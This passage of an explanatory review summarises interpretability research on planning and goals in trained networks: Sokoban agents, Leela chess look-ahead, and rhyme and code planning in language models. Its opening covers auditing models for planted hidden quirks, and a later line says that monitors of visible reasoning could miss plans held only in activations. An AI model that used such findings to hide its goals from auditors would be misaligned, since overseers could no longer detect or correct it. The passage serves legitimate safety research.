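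They then used "activation oracles", which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles' answers led to the correct quirk 41.1 per cent of the time for models that had learned it directly. The rate was 16.3 per cent for models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's outputs, and 5.6 per cent when that other model had learned it from pairs of better and worse responses. The researchers suggest that direct training may leave clues because its data has an unnatural style, which the imitators never encounter.

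These results raise the same doubt as Xu and Rivera's classifier. If two models behave alike but only one has a quirk that is easy to read, the tool may be detecting how the model learned the quirk. A goal that emerged gradually in ordinary training might be harder to detect. When Szablewski and colleagues came closer to those conditions by mixing the quirk into a model's original preference training, the oracles' success rate was 10.8 per cent. The oracles also generally did better when they could compare a model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk, but auditors of a real model may not have such a version. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether tools that help to find planted behaviours would help as much with behaviours that arise naturally.

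## Internal planning in agents trained to play Sokoban

Researchers have also looked for plans that developed in ordinary training. The most detailed evidence comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares.

The player can't pull a box, so many mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. A box pushed into a corridor may cut the player off from the other boxes. Even the first push can make the level unsolvable, which is why researchers often use Sokoban to study planning.

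### A network with no built-in planner

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of network whose memory has the same layout as the board. The most studied version has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square. The network updates a square's numbers using the current picture of the board, the numbers at that square and its immediate neighbours, and a rough summary of the whole board.

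The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a "tick". Its memory carries over to the next move, so a calculation can continue while the agent walks. The network has no built-in procedure for listing possible moves, simulating their results or comparing routes. The agent learns from reward alone: 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and a small penalty for every step.

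### Behaviour that looks like planning

Guez and colleagues chose to define planning by what an agent does, and tested for three properties they would expect of a planner.

The first was the ability to handle new situations. As in CoinRun, a program generates the levels. After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99 per cent of levels it had not seen. The next best network solved 96 per cent, and three networks with structures designed for planning solved between 56 and 84 per cent. The DRC had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by 3.5 per cent on levels with seven.

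The second was learning from little data. When the DRC trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a version with one layer and one tick.

The third was using extra time. Guez and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave the network more ticks but no new information. The agent then solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels.

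The agent also seems to make thinking time for itself. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and noticed that it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. This costs reward and achieves nothing on the board. They recorded 13,702 such cycles, most of which began in the first five steps of a level, and ran several tests to find out whether the agent was using them to think:

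- They made the agent stand still for six steps at the start. About 75 per cent of the early cycles disappeared.
- Whenever the agent was about to start a cycle, they made it stand still for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60 per cent of levels, it then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps.
- They trained new agents that could choose to stand still at a lower cost than moving. The cheaper this was, the more often the agents stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total time they spent on the two stayed roughly constant.

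These results are good evidence that most of the cycles give the network time to compute something, but what it computes need not be a plan. The network could instead use a rule of thumb, such as pushing each box towards the nearest target that no wall blocks. This rule would also work with seven boxes, and it would work better with more time because information about distant walls takes several ticks to spread across the network's memory. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell whether it is planning or using such a rule.

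### Three conditions for planning

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

Testing the first condition required a guess about how the network might represent a Sokoban plan. For each square, the network might record the direction in which a box will next be pushed off it, if that ever happens, and the side from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does. Each of these has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

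They then trained probes to read these values from the DRC's activations. The simplest probe used only one layer's 32 activations for one square and had 160 weights, far too few to solve a puzzle itself. For comparison, they trained similar probes on the picture of the board. The probes trained on activations did far better, so the network must have already computed much of the answer. Giving the activation probes the neighbouring squares as well hardly helped, which suggests the network stores its prediction for each square at that square.

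Taufeeque and colleagues found similar results in their own network, using harder levels. A probe for box movements had an F1 score of 86 per cent and correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of pushes 50 steps in advance.

A failed search for a plan is weak evidence that a network has none, because a probe can find only what a researcher thinks to look for. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained DRC and asked whether it planned, without showing them the earlier paper or letting them search the web. Their system recovered an average of 76 per cent of the earlier paper's 11 main findings. It did best on findings about what probes could read from the network and worst on findings about how the plans form and whether they affect behaviour. Other AI research systems recovered between 6 and 19 per cent, partly because they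 chose early on to probe for unsuitable things.

### How the plans change

Bush and colleagues' evidence for the second condition comes mainly from watching plans develop in levels they designed by hand. In one level, the network's first plan was to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target. This would have trapped the agent on the wrong side of the box, and the plan changed within a few ticks to a longer route that worked. In other levels, the first plan sent two boxes to the same target, and the network then reassigned one of them.

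The researchers also changed levels while the agent was playing. When a new wall blocked the planned route, the plan changed to go around it in all five examples. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the plan changed in only three of five. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for better ones. The network also planned routes from boxes to targets in levels with no agent, though it sometimes lost them after many steps.

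These examples are suggestive, but Bush and colleagues chose them to illustrate particular patterns, so they don't show how often each pattern occurs. A broader measurement used 1,000 levels in which the agent had to stand still for five steps, giving the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the plan that the probes read from the network matched the agent's later behaviour more and more closely. This improvement explains why thinking time helps, but a network that filled in a single route without evaluating it would also show it.

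### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues edited them. Each probe has a direction in the activations for every value it can read, such as "left" or "never". Adding the direction for "left" to a square's activations makes the probe more likely to read "left" there.

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. In 200 levels the routes were for the agent to walk along, and in another 200 they were for a box. The researchers edited the agent's activations, one layer at a time, to mark squares along the short route as "never" and to place a single arrow at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

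| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Same, random directions | Box takes the long route | Same, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success rates for random directions varied widely between sets, so some disturbances redirect the agent by luck. The probes' directions still worked much better, especially for the agent's own route. The researchers gave the network only the first arrow of the long route, and in the examples they examined, it filled in the rest of the plan.

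Moving an agent between two prepared routes is fairly easy. Taufeeque and colleagues used a more precise edit to try to change single pushes in ordinary hard levels. They changed a push to the intended direction 49 per cent of the time, or 82 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted any success. The edits seemed less likely to work when the new push would obviously get a box stuck, and the network usually returned to a better plan once the editing stopped. Edits to the agent's path worked only 7 per cent of the time, or 21 per cent by the more generous count. The network therefore seems to rely mainly on its plan for the boxes and work out the agent's path from it.

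Bush and colleagues also examined 50 versions of their network, saved at regular intervals early in training. The better the probes could read plans from a version, the more that version gained from five steps of thinking time. We would expect this if the plans caused the gains, but many things improve together during training, so the editing experiments are stronger evidence.

### Reading the plan without probes

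Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler way to read the plan. The network's three layers have 96 channels, each with one number per square. The researchers inspected the channels one at a time and found that many stand for a direction. For example, a high number at a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will be pushed right. They called these "path channels" and counted 59 of them: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that combine several directions. Some hold moves for roughly the next ten steps and others hold later moves, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square at different times.

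Because the channels have clear meanings, the researchers could also interpret the weights that connect them. These weights form small grids called kernels, which specify how much each neighbouring square contributes to a square's next value. The network applies the same kernels everywhere on the board. Several kinds of kernel work together to build a plan:

- Some place the first arrows next to boxes and targets.
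- "Plan extension kernels" lengthen a route by a square at a time. Some work forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. They favour continuing straight over turning.
- Others put negative numbers at walls and other obstacles. The extension kernels also spread these negative numbers along the route, which erases it.
- Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

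The drawing below shows a simplified example. B is a box, T is the target and # is a wall. An arrow on a square means the agent plans to push the box off that square in that direction. Assume the agent can always get behind the box, and that the route to the right starts out slightly stronger than the route down.

```
  1. Level         2. Extension     3. Pruning       4. New route

  B  .  .  #       →  →  →  #       →  .  .  #       ↓  .  .  #
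  .  #  #  #       .  #  #  #       .  #  #  #       ↓  #  #  #
  .  .  .  T       →  →  →  T       →  →  →  T       →  →  →  T
```

In the second picture, one route has grown forwards from the box and another backwards from the target. The third arrow in the top row would push the box into a wall. The negative number at the wall cancels that arrow first, then the one before it, and so on back towards the box. In the fourth picture, "right" has become so weak on the box's square that "down" replaces it. The new route grows downwards until it meets the one from the target, completing the plan.

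Taufeeque and colleagues tested the pruning step in a real level of 20 × 20 squares, where a route growing from the target ran into a wall. When they made the negative numbers near the wall positive, the network no longer abandoned the route, and its plan went through the wall. They then made the same edit in 512 levels, at places where a planned move had suddenly weakened next to a negative number. The edit prevented the weakening 85 per cent of the time in the channels for later moves and 49 per cent in those for the next few moves. The second figure may be lower because negative numbers in those channels also have other uses, such as settling the competition between directions.

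### Testing the path channels

If the path channels hold the plan, the network should perform badly without them. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by erasing the state a channel carried over from the previous move and letting the network recompute the channel from the current image. This removes stored plans but leaves the channel able to respond to the board.

| Channels erased | Fall in the share of levels solved |
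|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

The last row controls for the number of channels erased, since erasing 59 channels might do more damage than erasing 37, whatever they contain. Erasing path channels still did about four times as much damage as erasing an equal number of the remaining channels. The 10.5 per cent shows that the remaining channels also store something useful.

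The researchers also edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take, in 10,000 situations.

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that hold only the next action (two groups) | 98.9% and 99.7% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe from the 2024 study | 82.5% |
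| Agent probe from the 2024 study | 20.7% |

The near-perfect scores in the first row are the least informative about planning, since the channels in that row come just before the output and contain no later moves. The agent path channels scored lower partly because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. Even so, editing these channels worked much better than using the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues think that the probes also used channels that merely correlate with the plan, which improves prediction but doesn't help control the network.

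Understanding the mechanism should also make it possible to fix the network's failures. The original network solved a winding level of 15 × 15 squares but failed on the same pattern at 16 × 16, however much computing time it was given. On much larger boards, the values in the path channels faded as a route grew, and the plan disappeared after 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2. Without further training, the network then solved winding levels up to 25 × 25 and a 40 × 40 version of the level they had used to study pruning. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports that the plan went round in a loop at that strength. The network's usual output layers work only on 10 × 10 boards, so the researchers replaced them with a small probe that reads the next action.

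This is some of the strongest evidence for their account, because they used the account to find a change that let the network do something it couldn't do before. They also found path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random seeds, using an automatic method that identifies the channels less accurately than manual inspection.

Their account doesn't yet explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan.

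### Whether this counts as search

The two studies led by Taufeeque reach different conclusions about search. In 2024, the researchers reported, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. They couldn't find a value for each plan in the activations. They also compared the network with A*, a standard search algorithm, and found that levels on which A* examined more positions did not, in general, require more computing time from the network.

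In a level with two equally good routes, the 2025 study found competing plans for both in the path channels at first. The slightly stronger plan suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

However, the network tends to choose whichever route it completes first, and does not seem to work out how good each complete route is. Taufeeque and colleagues started it off with two partly drawn routes to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route had two squares left to fill in, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. Since routes grow at a limited speed, the first one completed is usually also the shortest.

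The network searches in a limited sense. It represents alternative routes and rejects those that run into obstacles. This is a simple way of predicting consequences, so the network arguably meets Bush and colleagues' second condition. But it chooses between workable routes by how quickly and strongly each one activates, without comparing their results. Looking only for a stored value for each plan, as researchers did in 2024, would miss this kind of search.

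### How much depends on the grid

The DRC is unusually well suited to this kind of planning. Its memory is a map of the board, and its updates spread information from square to square, so the network can extend a route one square at a time. When Guez and colleagues replaced the map with a plain list of numbers, the network solved only 74 per cent of levels. A small network with this list memory also gained nothing from extra computation time.

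Memory between moves seems to matter less. Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study included a ResNet, a network that also processes the board as a grid but keeps no memory between moves. A probe predicted its box pushes about as well as the DRC's, with an F1 score of 84.5 per cent. The ResNet's plan improved from layer to layer within a move but not from one move to the next. It solved 59 per cent of the medium-difficulty levels, compared with 77 per cent for the DRC.

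*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) studied this trade-off between layers and time in new Sokoban agents. With about the same computation per move, networks that kept their memory between moves outperformed those that didn't, and needed only two to four layers to perform best. The researchers then applied Bush and colleagues' probes to two of the networks with memory. The four-layer network had a more complete plan at the start of a level, but the two-layer network caught up within a few moves. A shallow network can therefore spread its planning over several moves, which fits the finding that agents walk in circles to gain time.

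All the networks in which these researchers found plans process the board as a grid. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence from a simplified version of Pac-Man, which is also played on a grid, but say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that other types of network, such as the transformers used for language, may learn a different algorithm. In a network that doesn't use a grid, researchers would have to find out how it represents situations before they could look for a planned sequence of them.

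### A way of reaching a goal

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) conclude that the DRC is a "mesa-optimiser", a 2019 term for a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. They also argue that its goal differs slightly from its training reward. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step in training, but the path channels contain nothing that represents the length of a route.

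In ordinary levels, the agent usually takes short routes, so an observer who fitted a reward function to its behaviour would probably infer that its goal is to save steps. The experiment with the two partly drawn routes showed that the preference for short routes is a side effect of how fast they grow inside the network. The mismatch between the inferred goal and the mechanism is harmless here, and it appeared only when the researchers set the network's memory by hand. For other tests of goal-directedness, it means that a reward function can predict behaviour well without describing how the network chooses.

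The evidence that the DRC plans is much stronger than the evidence about what it is planning for. A system can search for routes without having a goal of its own, as a satellite navigation system does when somebody enters a destination. The DRC's destination seems to come from the target squares, since the network builds routes backwards from them. It also finds new routes to targets when walls appear, the kind of flexibility that Lee and McShea look for in goal-directed behaviour.

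However, nearly all these experiments changed the agent's route but not its destination. In training, the reward always came from putting boxes on target squares that looked the same, so the agent's goal could be to finish the level, to cover squares of a certain colour, or to join boxes to such squares. As with Langosco and colleagues' coin agent, researchers can't tell from the training levels which goal it learned. They could test this by changing what the targets look like, or by editing the network's activations so that it represents a target on an empty square, much as Mini and colleagues did with cheese in the maze network. If the DRC then planned a route to the empty square, they would have found the part of the network that sets its destination. They would still need levels with altered targets to learn which features of a real target it responds to.

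## Look-ahead in a chess network, and moves that override it

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess program whose neural network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Information can pass directly between any two squares, rather than spreading from neighbour to neighbour as in the Sokoban networks. Leela's network also makes only one pass through its 15 layers for each position, so any look-ahead it does has to happen within that pass.

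In normal play, a search program outside the network builds a tree of possible continuations. The network guides the search with two outputs: a policy, which gives a probability to every legal move, and a value, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Training adjusts the policy to match how often the search tried each move in games that Leela played against itself. To study the network, researchers switch off the search and use the policy alone, which is still far stronger than most amateurs. A bot that played this way on the website Lichess, using a slightly smaller network, reached ratings above 2600.

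### Evidence that the network looks ahead

A strong network such as Leela might rely on rules of thumb, such as attacking two pieces at once with a knight. So Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for positions where such rules would probably fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of play. They discarded puzzles that Leela failed and puzzles in which a much smaller network gave any of the winning side's moves in that line more than a 10 per cent probability. They also discarded those in which the smaller network didn't give the opponent's best reply a high probability. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

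In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Each player's turn counts as one move, so the checkmate is the third move. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook's move to h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight's move to g6.

Jenner and colleagues tested this by patching. For each puzzle they made a slightly altered version, for example with one pawn added, in which Leela no longer favoured the winning move but the small network's choice barely changed. They copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the fall in the log odds of the winning move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough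 to cut a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Patching the most important other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would cut a probability from 50 to 37 per cent.

A transformer moves information between squares through attention heads. Each head assigns a weight to every pair of the 64 squares, which makes 4,096 weights. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square, such as from h4 to g6. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

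Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. "Knight heads", for example, connect squares that are a knight's move apart. Jenner and colleagues suspected that the network uses these heads to compute what a piece could do after the third move. In puzzles with longer lines, they cut the links leading out of the square where the third move ends, only in heads that matched the piece that had moved there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Cutting links in heads for other pieces, or from a random square, had little effect. This is their most direct evidence that the network predicts the consequences of a future move.

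Finally, a probe predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a copy of the network with random weights, so the higher accuracy depended on what the network had learned in training.

Together these results are good evidence that Leela looks ahead in these puzzles, but the selection favoured puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. This was true of 83 per cent of the selected puzzles but only 47 per cent of the original ones, and the effects were weaker when the reply went elsewhere. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which it would have to do to count as searching.

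### Longer lines and competing lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applies the same kinds of test to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the square of the seventh move, which is the player's own fourth, had a small effect, and a probe for that move did only slightly better than one on a random network. Seven moves is therefore probably close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

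The results depended heavily on the position. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player's next move went to a different square. It also mattered more when checkmate was near, while another head mattered more in other positions. The same patterns appeared further along a line, with the third, fourth and fifth moves in place of the first three. This suggests that the network uses a general method rather than a separate rule for each depth. However, Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't determine whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

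Cruz also looked for puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles met this and several other conditions. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. The network therefore seems to look ahead along both lines.

This is not yet evidence that the network compares them, because probabilities have to add up to 1, so weakening one move automatically strengthens the others. If two moves each have a probability of 50 per cent and patching lowers the score of one by 1, the other rises to 73 per cent, even if the network worked out the two lines separately. The head in layer 12 did appear to handle each line independently. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* that a newer Leela network also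 processes different candidate moves largely in parallel. Like the Sokoban network, Leela may follow several lines and choose whichever ends up strongest, without a separate step that compares their outcomes.

### Right answers that disappear

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026) found thousands of positions in which the chess network Leela looks ahead and finds the winning move but plays a different one.

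They read a move from each layer by switching off what later layers add and passing the result to the network's usual output. In a tournament between these choices, ratings rose from 609 for layer 0 to 1,117 for layer 11, 1,670 for layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network, which ends with layer 14. The network never plays the earlier layers' choices, because the later layers always run, but the steady improvement suggests that those choices are meaningful.

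In many puzzles, a middle layer rated the winning move highest but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them, using much the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues. They also required the full network to give each of the winning side's later moves a probability above 50 per cent after the earlier moves had been played. The network could therefore find the rest of the winning line but did not choose its first move. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of these puzzles. In 68.3 per cent, the network's top choice was a quiet move, one that neither captures anything nor gives check.

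In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two moves, starting with a queen capture on f1 that gives check. The table shows the probability of this move and two alternatives at different points in the network.

| Read from | Queen takes on f1 (wins) | Queen takes on h2 (loses) | Queen retreats to c8 (loses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.02% |
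| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 23.6% | 0.01% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.06% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

Layer 0 probably gave the winning capture a high probability because early layers tend to favour captures, not because the network had looked ahead. It also gave 24 per cent to a capture on h2 that loses the queen. By layer 12 the probability of the losing capture had fallen almost to zero and that of the winning one had risen to 88 per cent, as one would expect if the network had followed both lines further. The last two layers then reversed the choice.

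The network's value output conflicts with its final choice. When the researchers gave the network the position after each move, it put Black's chance of winning at 99.8 per cent after the capture on f1 and 0.3 per cent after the retreat. Across the forgotten puzzles, the value output rated the position after the winning move above the one after the network's chosen move 97.0 per cent of the time. In Langosco and colleagues' coin agent, the part that estimated future reward also conflicted with the part that chose actions.

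### Whether look-ahead had failed

The network still appears to look ahead in these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests from the 2024 study to check whether a breakdown in look-ahead could explain the failures. Patching gave the same pattern as before. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that the network solved. In 61.6 per cent of forgotten puzzles, cutting the single link in layer 12 had a larger effect than cutting all the head's other links together. In the mate in two, cutting that link reduced the final probability of the winning move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent, so most of the small probability that remained depended on look-ahead.

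They counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle when patching the third move's square did more damage than at least 95 per cent of patches to random squares. By this standard, look-ahead was present in 85.9 per cent of the forgotten puzzles they could test.

Showing that look-ahead produced the right answer in the middle layers is harder. Among puzzles with look-ahead in which layer 13 still preferred the winning move, cutting the link changed the preferred move in 29.9 per cent, compared with 9.8 per cent for cutting the head's other 4,095 links. Cutting the matching link in a second head as well raised the 29.9 per cent to 44.4 per cent. Both figures are minimum estimates, because the information can also travel by other routes. In some of the remaining puzzles, however, the middle layers may have favoured the winning move only because it was a capture or a check.

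### A late shift towards safe play

To find out what changes in the late layers, Sandmann and colleagues used measures from Stockfish 8, an older chess program with hand-written rules for judging things like king safety and threats. For each layer they calculated the average change in each measure:

average change = Σ (probability of a move × change the move causes)

For example, suppose a layer gives 80 per cent probability to a sacrifice that lowers king safety by 10 points, and 20 per cent to a defensive move that raises it by 20. The average change in king safety is 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 20 = −4, so the layer favours riskier moves. In Leela, the early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the late layers increasingly favoured protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

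The researchers then steered the network's activations against this shift. They used positions from ordinary games to find the direction that makes the network favour reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations at layer 13 the opposite way. They chose the strength of the push using a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6 to about 92.5 per cent. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. The same push recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles outside that set. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

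This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the failures, but the 71.7 per cent may overstate how often it was the only obstacle. The winning first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles, so making the network more aggressive in general should help. The same steering also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier answer to recover. Sandmann and colleagues found that favouring these types of move explained only part of the effect. When they steered at layer 2 instead, about three-quarters of the improvement appeared only in the final layer. This fits the idea that steering weakened the override better than the idea that it strengthened the solution in the middle layers.

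Lin and colleagues found a similar case in the newer Leela network. White could give checkmate at once, but the network gave that move only 28.8 per cent and preferred a pawn capture at 35.8 per cent. They concluded that the network had weighted defensive considerations involving a pawn on g2 too heavily. They studied this position in detail but did not measure how often such mistakes occur.

### Whether the late layers are making a mistake

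Leela's policy learns to imitate the outside search, so it might have learned from the search to avoid these winning moves. Sandmann and colleagues ruled this out by running the training version of the search on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1 per cent of the search's visits went to the winning move. The network would therefore have learned to favour that move if these positions had come up in training, but they probably never did.

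The late layers' bias against sacrifices may still be sensible. These layers make the network much stronger overall, and the last one alone adds about 600 rating points. Most sacrifices in ordinary games are bad, and a network that can look only a few moves ahead will sometimes misjudge a bad one as good. Suppose the middle layers favour a sacrifice in 100 ordinary positions, and it wins in only 20. A late layer that rejects all 100 will miss 20 wins and avoid 80 blunders. But a collection of puzzles would include only the 20 wins, so the same layer would appear only to do harm. Sandmann and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, that the network applies a habit that suits its training games to rare positions where that habit is wrong.

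On this reading, the network's only goal could be to win, and its late layers could reflect a belief that sacrifices usually fail. A network that also valued safety for its own sake would reject sacrifices too. Steering doesn't distinguish these explanations, because it could make the network care less about the opponent's threats or judge them less dangerous.

### When internal and behavioural tests disagree

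Leela computes the winning line and then chooses another move, so looking at only its middle layers or only its moves leads to wrong conclusions about the whole network. In the mate in two, someone who looked only at the middle layers would conclude that Leela had found the winning move and would play it, while someone who only watched it play would conclude that it had missed the mate or did not have winning as a goal. Fitting a reward function to its moves in the forgotten puzzles would probably lead to another wrong conclusion, that its goal was to stay safe.

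A probe or a patching experiment can therefore show that a network has computed how to achieve something without showing that it will act on that result. This is true even when the information affects behaviour, as it did here, because it can raise a move's probability without making that move the most likely one. An auditor who sees a network not take an opportunity also can't infer that the network failed to detect it.

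Whether Leela counts as goal-directed also depends on whether the system being tested is the network alone or the full program, which adds an outside search. With the search switched on, Leela played the winning move in 53.7 per cent of forgotten puzzles when the search was limited to 8 positions, and in 97.8 per cent when the limit was 800. The search can correct the policy's mistake because it evaluates the positions that follow each move. A behavioural test of the full program would therefore show a strong tendency to win in positions where the network alone fails.

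A network can also be trained to play worse than its knowledge allows. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a chess network that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating, including their mistakes. The study used positions where Maia-2 blundered at the lowest rating but found the best move at the highest. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96 per cent accurate at every rating. Retraining only the output layer raised the network's accuracy at the lowest ratings from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent on positions it had not trained on. The information needed for good moves was therefore available even when the network played badly. Unlike Leela, Maia-2 was doing what it was trained to do, so its blunders are little evidence that it lacks ability or fails to pursue its training objective.

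## Planning ahead inside language models

The chess network chooses a move in a single pass, but a language model makes a new pass for every token it writes. In the main stage of training, it learns only to predict the next token of existing text, but it might still settle on something to write later and choose the words in between to lead up to it. A monitor that reads the model's visible reasoning can see a plan written there but could miss one that exists only in the activations.

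### A rhyme chosen in advance

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model, completes rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have done this by writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only at the last word, and Anthropic reports that its researchers had expected something like that.

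Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce much of the model's internal computation using 30 million features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They then traced which features contributed to the word "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

The researchers tested this by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed too. When they suppressed the rhyming feature instead, the line ended in "jaguar", according to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*. They also inserted "green", a planned word from another poem, and the model wrote a line that ended in "green". The same change at other tokens did not affect the last word. In a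 random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word, "rabbit" or "green", 70 per cent of the time.

The study by Lindsey and colleagues is good evidence that the model can choose the last word of a line first and write towards it. The study found a representation of that word but not of the whole sequence leading to it, which would be a fuller plan. It is also unclear how often the model plans. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Inserting a word shows that the model can use a plan researchers give it, but not that it usually makes one.

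### Planning or improvising

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, proposed a test that works for many kinds of text. They count a model as planning a later word if one of its features meets two conditions:

1. The feature promotes the later word, which means that the word is among those it would make most likely if it fed directly into the network's output.
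2. Suppressing the feature early changes the next token, changes at least one token between that and the later word, and removes the later word from the text.

If a feature promotes the word but affects the text only just before the word appears, they call this improvisation.

Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model, continued the line about the carrot with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both conditions, and those that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the last word. Gemma therefore seems to have improvised the kind of rhyme that Claude planned, a difference that readers could not have detected from the two couplets alone.

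The researchers also examined 60 programming problems that the model had solved. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and did not classify the other 36. In one problem, the model had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which Python numbers 1. The model wrote a comma after the name of the list to make room for a sorting rule containing "1". When the researchers suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

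Some of these cases may not involve a plan. A feature that promotes "1" could represent the instruction to use the second item, so suppressing it would remove part of the task. In another problem, the earliest "planning" feature was in the network's first layer, at the word "find" in the problem statement. It seems unlikely that the network had already worked out the formula it later wrote.

Nainani and colleagues also tested the base version of Gemma, which had no instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). It solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. In one failure, the base model had features for both the right formula and a wrong one, and suppressing the features for the wrong one led it to the right answer. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning improves planning but doesn't create it. The base model may also have done worse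 on the planning problems simply because they were harder.

### Preparing for later words without a plan

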